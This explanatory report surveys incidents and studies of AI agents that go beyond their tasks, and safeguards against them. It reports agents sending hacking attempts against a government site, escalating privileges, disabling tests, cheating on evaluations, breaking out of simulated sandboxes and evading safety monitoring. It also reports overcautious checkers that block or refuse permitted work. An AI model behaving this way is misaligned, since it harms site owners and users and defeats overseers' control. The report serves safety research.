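Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) summarises findings from Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, on a case that may or may not be one of these. On 17 June, agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website, including a basic hacking attempt. The statistics seemed to match a question about school counsellors and bullying in a public benchmark for search agents. The attempt apparently failed,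 and the department found no effect on its services. Transluce says the tactics are consistent with activity previously linked to OpenAI, but it doesn't confidently attribute the attempt to the company.

If these reports are right, they matter more than the modest damage suggests. An agent told to break into something in a hacking test may have picked the wrong target. That can't explain the behavior of an agent looking up school statistics, which should have reported that it couldn't find the figures. But the evidence is limited, because nobody has published the agents' full instructions or the number of similar searches that ended normally.

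### Faulty tests or misaligned persistence?

The design of the tests may explain some of this behavior. OpenAI set tasks that no agent could complete and connected the agents through a shared server. Anthropic's prompts described a live internet connection as a simulation. AISI gave agents internet access without telling them what was off limits. All three had removed safeguards that ordinary users would have had, and OpenAI reports far fewer attacks on infrastructure in preliminary tests with its product's scaffold and prompt. Anthropic found no sign that a model in its incidents was pursuing a goal of its own.

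But bad tests can't explain why many of OpenAI's agents, and Opus 4.7 in all four of its runs, carried on after recognising that they had gone too far. Bad tests also can't explain the AISI runs in which the agent could have solved the challenge properly. Many models seem willing to take shortcuts, since AISI had already found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least some of the time, according to Axios.

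The models may have learned this in training. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself extra privileges on the machine, changed the time and received a reward for it. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. The theory of maximisers predicts roughly this result from more reinforcement learning, but a habit that training happened to reward would look much the same.

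To test the connection between training and behaviour directly, Anthropic further trained an advanced model on 80 environments in which the company knew that models could cheat. It then put the model in simulated scenarios that drew on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It also repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cyber scenarios.

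This comparison is the best evidence that the fault lies partly in the models, because only the training changed while the scenarios stayed the same. It shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents. Anthropic deliberately filled the training with flawed environments, and another language model made up the results of every tool call. The comparison also makes Anthropic's own products look good, so an independent replication would be useful.

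Both explanations can be true, since a training task is also a kind of test and can be faulty in the same way. Anthropic says that environments which models can cheat in, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. When it froze changes to its training environments in April to review them, it flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A model that has been rewarded for finding workarounds to broken training tasks is likely to look for them when a test is broken too. Faulty tests would then explain why the problems at OpenAI were concentrated in the unsolved tasks, and misaligned persistence would explain why the agents kept going when they couldn't solve them.

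A controlled comparison could show how much each contributes. Researchers could give the same model matched tasks, half of them solvable and half not, and tell it in only some of the runs which systems are off limits. If the violations disappeared whenever the task was solvable and the limits were clear, better tests would solve most of the problem. Anthropic has begun something similar by rerunning its models with targeted changes to the environment. Because the models might suspect a test, it would also help to include some dull requests, such as looking up school statistics on a site that doesn't have them.

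## What limits, approvals and safeguards have been shown to do

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three programming agents on 128 ordinary maintenance jobs, such as restarting services or clearing out old files, first with vague limits and then with clear ones.

### Stating the scope

In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't specify whose. According to the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's as well. A separate model, called a permission checker, approved or blocked the agents' actions in the user's place, and it approved this deletion.

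Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that was not in the request or the results of earlier tool calls. Yang and colleagues then added the rules to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. They also had the agents repeat the jobs from the start.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Repeated jobs left in the correct state |
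|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | 25% → 94% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | 34% → 99% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | 21% → 49% |

In the 384 repeated jobs, no agent proposed a single out-of-scope action.

This is a best case, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the relevant rules beforehand and would probably forget some. Stating a rule also doesn't enforce it, as Lemkin's code freeze showed. Stated rules help only with overrun, since a user with a harmful goal will state a harmful scope.

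The wording of the goal also affects how much agents cheat. *CheatBench* (2026) includes a chess task whose original goal was to beat the best chess programs. Cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed the goal to demonstrating chess ability against other players. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to tasks also reduced cheating, but not reliably.

### Giving the agent a way to give up

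An agent that is stuck needs an acceptable alternative to finishing the task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 programming repairs that agents could normally attempt and added obstacles, such as a folder that only an administrator could change. For each run, they identified the point at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help, which came after about seven or eight steps on average.

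In 98.6% of the runs that needed help, the agent gathered enough evidence to stop, but a third of these runs continued to the 80-step cap. Some agents tried to obtain extra privileges or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every request for extra privileges that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task to a person and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an undesired request after the evidence had appeared fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents also handed over a few tasks where trying again would have worked. The tool made almost no difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. For that model, the researchers had the scaffold detect the evidence and prompt a review of the remaining work.

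Other experiments had similar results. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* summarises a study of eight models in which combining a policy against reward hacking with a way to report problems cut the hacking rate from 23.6% to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in completed tasks. It also describes an experiment that gave GPT-5 programming tasks with conflicting tests. An instruction to stop and report the conflict reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on larger ones. Letting the agent ask for human help lowered the rate on larger tasks to 9%.

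Permission to stop can also lead an agent to stop even when it should continue, as it did for the top-ranked agent in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

### Hard limits

A hard limit on steps keeps an agent from running on too long and, if the developer sets it well, cuts off few runs that would have finished. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 98.5% of the runs without a lasting obstacle finished within the 80-step limit. But an agent that had enough evidence by step 8 to see that its task was hopeless could still continue for 72 more steps, and the undesired requests occurred during those steps. A much lower limit would have prevented some of them, but would presumably have cut off many ordinary repairs too.

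A cap therefore limits how much an overrun costs, if it covers the whole loop. It doesn't prevent harm that takes only a few steps, such as deleting a database. It's also nearly useless against harmful goals, because the person with the goal usually sets the cap. For example, the attack agent that Symantec caught had a limit of 100,000 steps.

### Approval by people

Asking a person to approve risky actions could in principle address both problems. The person may notice that an agent has gone beyond its task, and a company can require approval from someone other than the user who set the goal. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" over and over stop paying close attention.

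Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

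Claude Code's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers let through. The testers blocked only 6 that the checker allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, too small a gain to justify about a thousand interruptions.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer whose own database is at risk. Real users don't seem very attentive either. They approve 97% of permission requests, although many of these are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so people may do better when they review one important decision instead of many small ones.

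In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approval by another model

An automatic checker can be good at catching destructive commands but still miss many actions that go beyond the agent's task. This may explain why Claude Code's checker approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions in the study by Yang and colleagues, despite the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous, whereas deleting a colleague's old files looks like routine tidying unless the checker has been told that it's forbidden.

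Using a stronger model doesn't necessarily make a checker better. When Yang and colleagues switched the model behind Claude Code's checker to Claude Opus 5.5, the number of out-of-scope actions the checker approved fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused to give a verdict in every case that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On another set of tasks, the checker blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions after the same change, up from 23.

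OpenAI has a similar checker for Codex, called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Without Auto-review, all 720 actions would have needed a user's approval.

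In tests with invented examples, Auto-review rejected 90.3% of actions that went too far, such as sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended. OpenAI warns that it does not guarantee security. It checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, so an agent can still do harm inside the sandbox. OpenAI's own testers also found cases where Auto-review wrongly approved commands.

### OpenAI's experiments after the July incident

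The agents that attacked Hugging Face had neither Auto-review nor the instructions OpenAI gives its products. OpenAI later built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym try to compromise infrastructure outside their task. Using the scaffold and system prompt from the production version of Codex could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the plainer prompts used for research models. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on some of the records from the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

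These results are encouraging, but the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them on its own products. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the baseline rate. It also changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Its report describes the scaffold as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another.

A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when thousands of agents are running. Suppose 2,000 out of 20,000 agents (invented numbers) would have attacked infrastructure under the research prompts. After a hundredfold reduction, 20 still would. In July the agents shared what they found, so a few successful agents could have helped many others.

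The experiments mainly concern overrun, since an attacker who builds a scaffold can leave OpenAI's instructions out.

### Checks that advise and checks that halt

A safety warning stops an agent only if someone or something acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents and let the run continue. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) shows that software can also ignore warnings. Wang tested agents that draft a plan, criticise it and revise it, planting a malicious step in the plan and putting it back after every revision. In one condition, the scaffold logged any safety warning from the agent's self-criticism and carried on, as all five frameworks the paper examined do by default. In the other, a warning ended the run.

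The planted step succeeded in 48.3% of runs when warnings were only advice and in 10.8% when they halted the run. With halting, the rate was 2% or less for the five commercial models in the main test. The halting check wrongly ended only about 2% of harmless tasks.

The reasoning behind this is simple. If a check detects a bad step with probability *d*, and the scaffold acts on the warning with probability *e*, then

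chance that the check stops a bad step = *d* × *e*

When *e* is zero, improving the detector has no effect. Wang estimates *d* at about 0.71 and argues that attacks should succeed almost always without halting and at least 29% of the time with it. The measured rates were much lower, at 48.3% without halting and 10.8% with it, presumably because many planted steps fail for other reasons. Multiplying the measured 48.3% by (1 − 0.71) gives a closer prediction of about 14% for attacks with halting.

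Halting fails when the scaffold can't interpret the warning. On a larger set of tasks, the planted step still succeeded in 31.7% of runs with Grok-4.3, whose verdicts the scaffold often couldn't read. Wang trained a small model to interpret unclear verdicts, and it missed 0.71% of them, compared with 15.0% for fixed rules. But with one kind of unclear verdict, it halted every harmless task.

Wang's test covers third-party tampering with an agent's plan, so it doesn't directly measure overrun or harmful goals, but the same weakness can affect checks for either. Once Yang and colleagues stated the scope, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, nearly always because their effects seemed small or reversible.

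### Training agents to refuse

Refusal training addresses harmful goals, but it has mostly been done in conversations. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, instead trained four open-weight models for agent work. At each step the agent makes a plan, optionally writes a safety check, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool that ends the run with a justification.

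To train this behaviour, the researchers had the model attempt each task four times. A second model compared every pair of attempts and picked the safer and more appropriate one, or declared a tie. Attempts that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. With this method, the researchers didn't have to write one fixed safety standard to fit every task.

These are the results on AgentHarm, which none of the models had seen in this training:

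| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% → 9% | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9% → 8% | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 6% → 9% | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2% → 3% | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B became clearly safer after the training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking refused many more harmless tasks, with almost no reduction in harm. Phi-4, which had refused nearly half of the harmless tasks before the training, became more useful but somewhat less safe.

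Small differences in the table mean little, because most of the results come from a single training run. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times in the same way, its harm score ranged from 3% to 15%. Every score was below the original 18%, so the improvement is probably real.

Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the safety instructions and the refusal tool without training either model. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90% for both, but GPT-4o also refused 19% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%. The starting figure of zero is doubtful, because GPT-4o refused about half of the harmful tasks in the original AgentHarm study. The paper may not have counted refusals that a model wrote without a refusal tool. The harm scores, which are more informative, fell from 31% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 11% to 6% for GPT-5.

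Refusal training does little to prevent overrun when the goal is harmless and the agent doesn't recognise its next step as unsafe. It may also help less when an attacker splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests.

### Misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is another safeguard against harmful goals. According to OpenAI, the filters in its products would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. This is unsurprising, because a filter that blocks attacks on software would have ended the test before any agent went beyond its task.

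A classifier of this kind therefore can't do much about ordinary overrun. A cyber filter would not have protected Yue's inbox, because deleting emails is not a dangerous request. Classifiers also block some legitimate security work, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own. They cover only models that run behind them, which excludes open-weight models on private computers and hijacked models without a filter.

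### A stop control outside the agent

A control that cuts off the model or its tools works against both overrun and harmful goals because, as in Munirathinam's experiment, it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It remains uncertain whether anyone will use the control in time.

OpenAI is developing tools that let staff halt all test runs of a certain kind at once. It is also extending software that monitors the models' written reasoning and alerts people to signs of trouble. It aims to send these alerts within 30 minutes. If the recipients of a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody responds.

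The pause rule would have been useful in June, when staff had an alert but no such deadline. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It reached this conclusion afterwards, knowing what to look for, and hasn't published how often the monitoring raises false alarms. False alarms are the rule's main drawback, because every uncertain alert will interrupt useful work.

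### What the law requires and what developers disclose

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents, because interrupting one halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish. The article also covers the danger that overseers will rely too much on a system's output, a problem similar to approval fatigue.

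The EU has postponed the duty, which was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Many agents won't be covered even then, because the classification depends largely on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that tidies an inbox would not.

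For now, users mostly depend on the stop controls that developers choose to provide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and found a way to pause or stop the agent in 20 cases. Four products that run autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, even if only one agent is misbehaving.

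Developers disclose even less about testing. Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. The researchers didn't try the controls themselves, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries, so the index may be missing some stop controls or test results.
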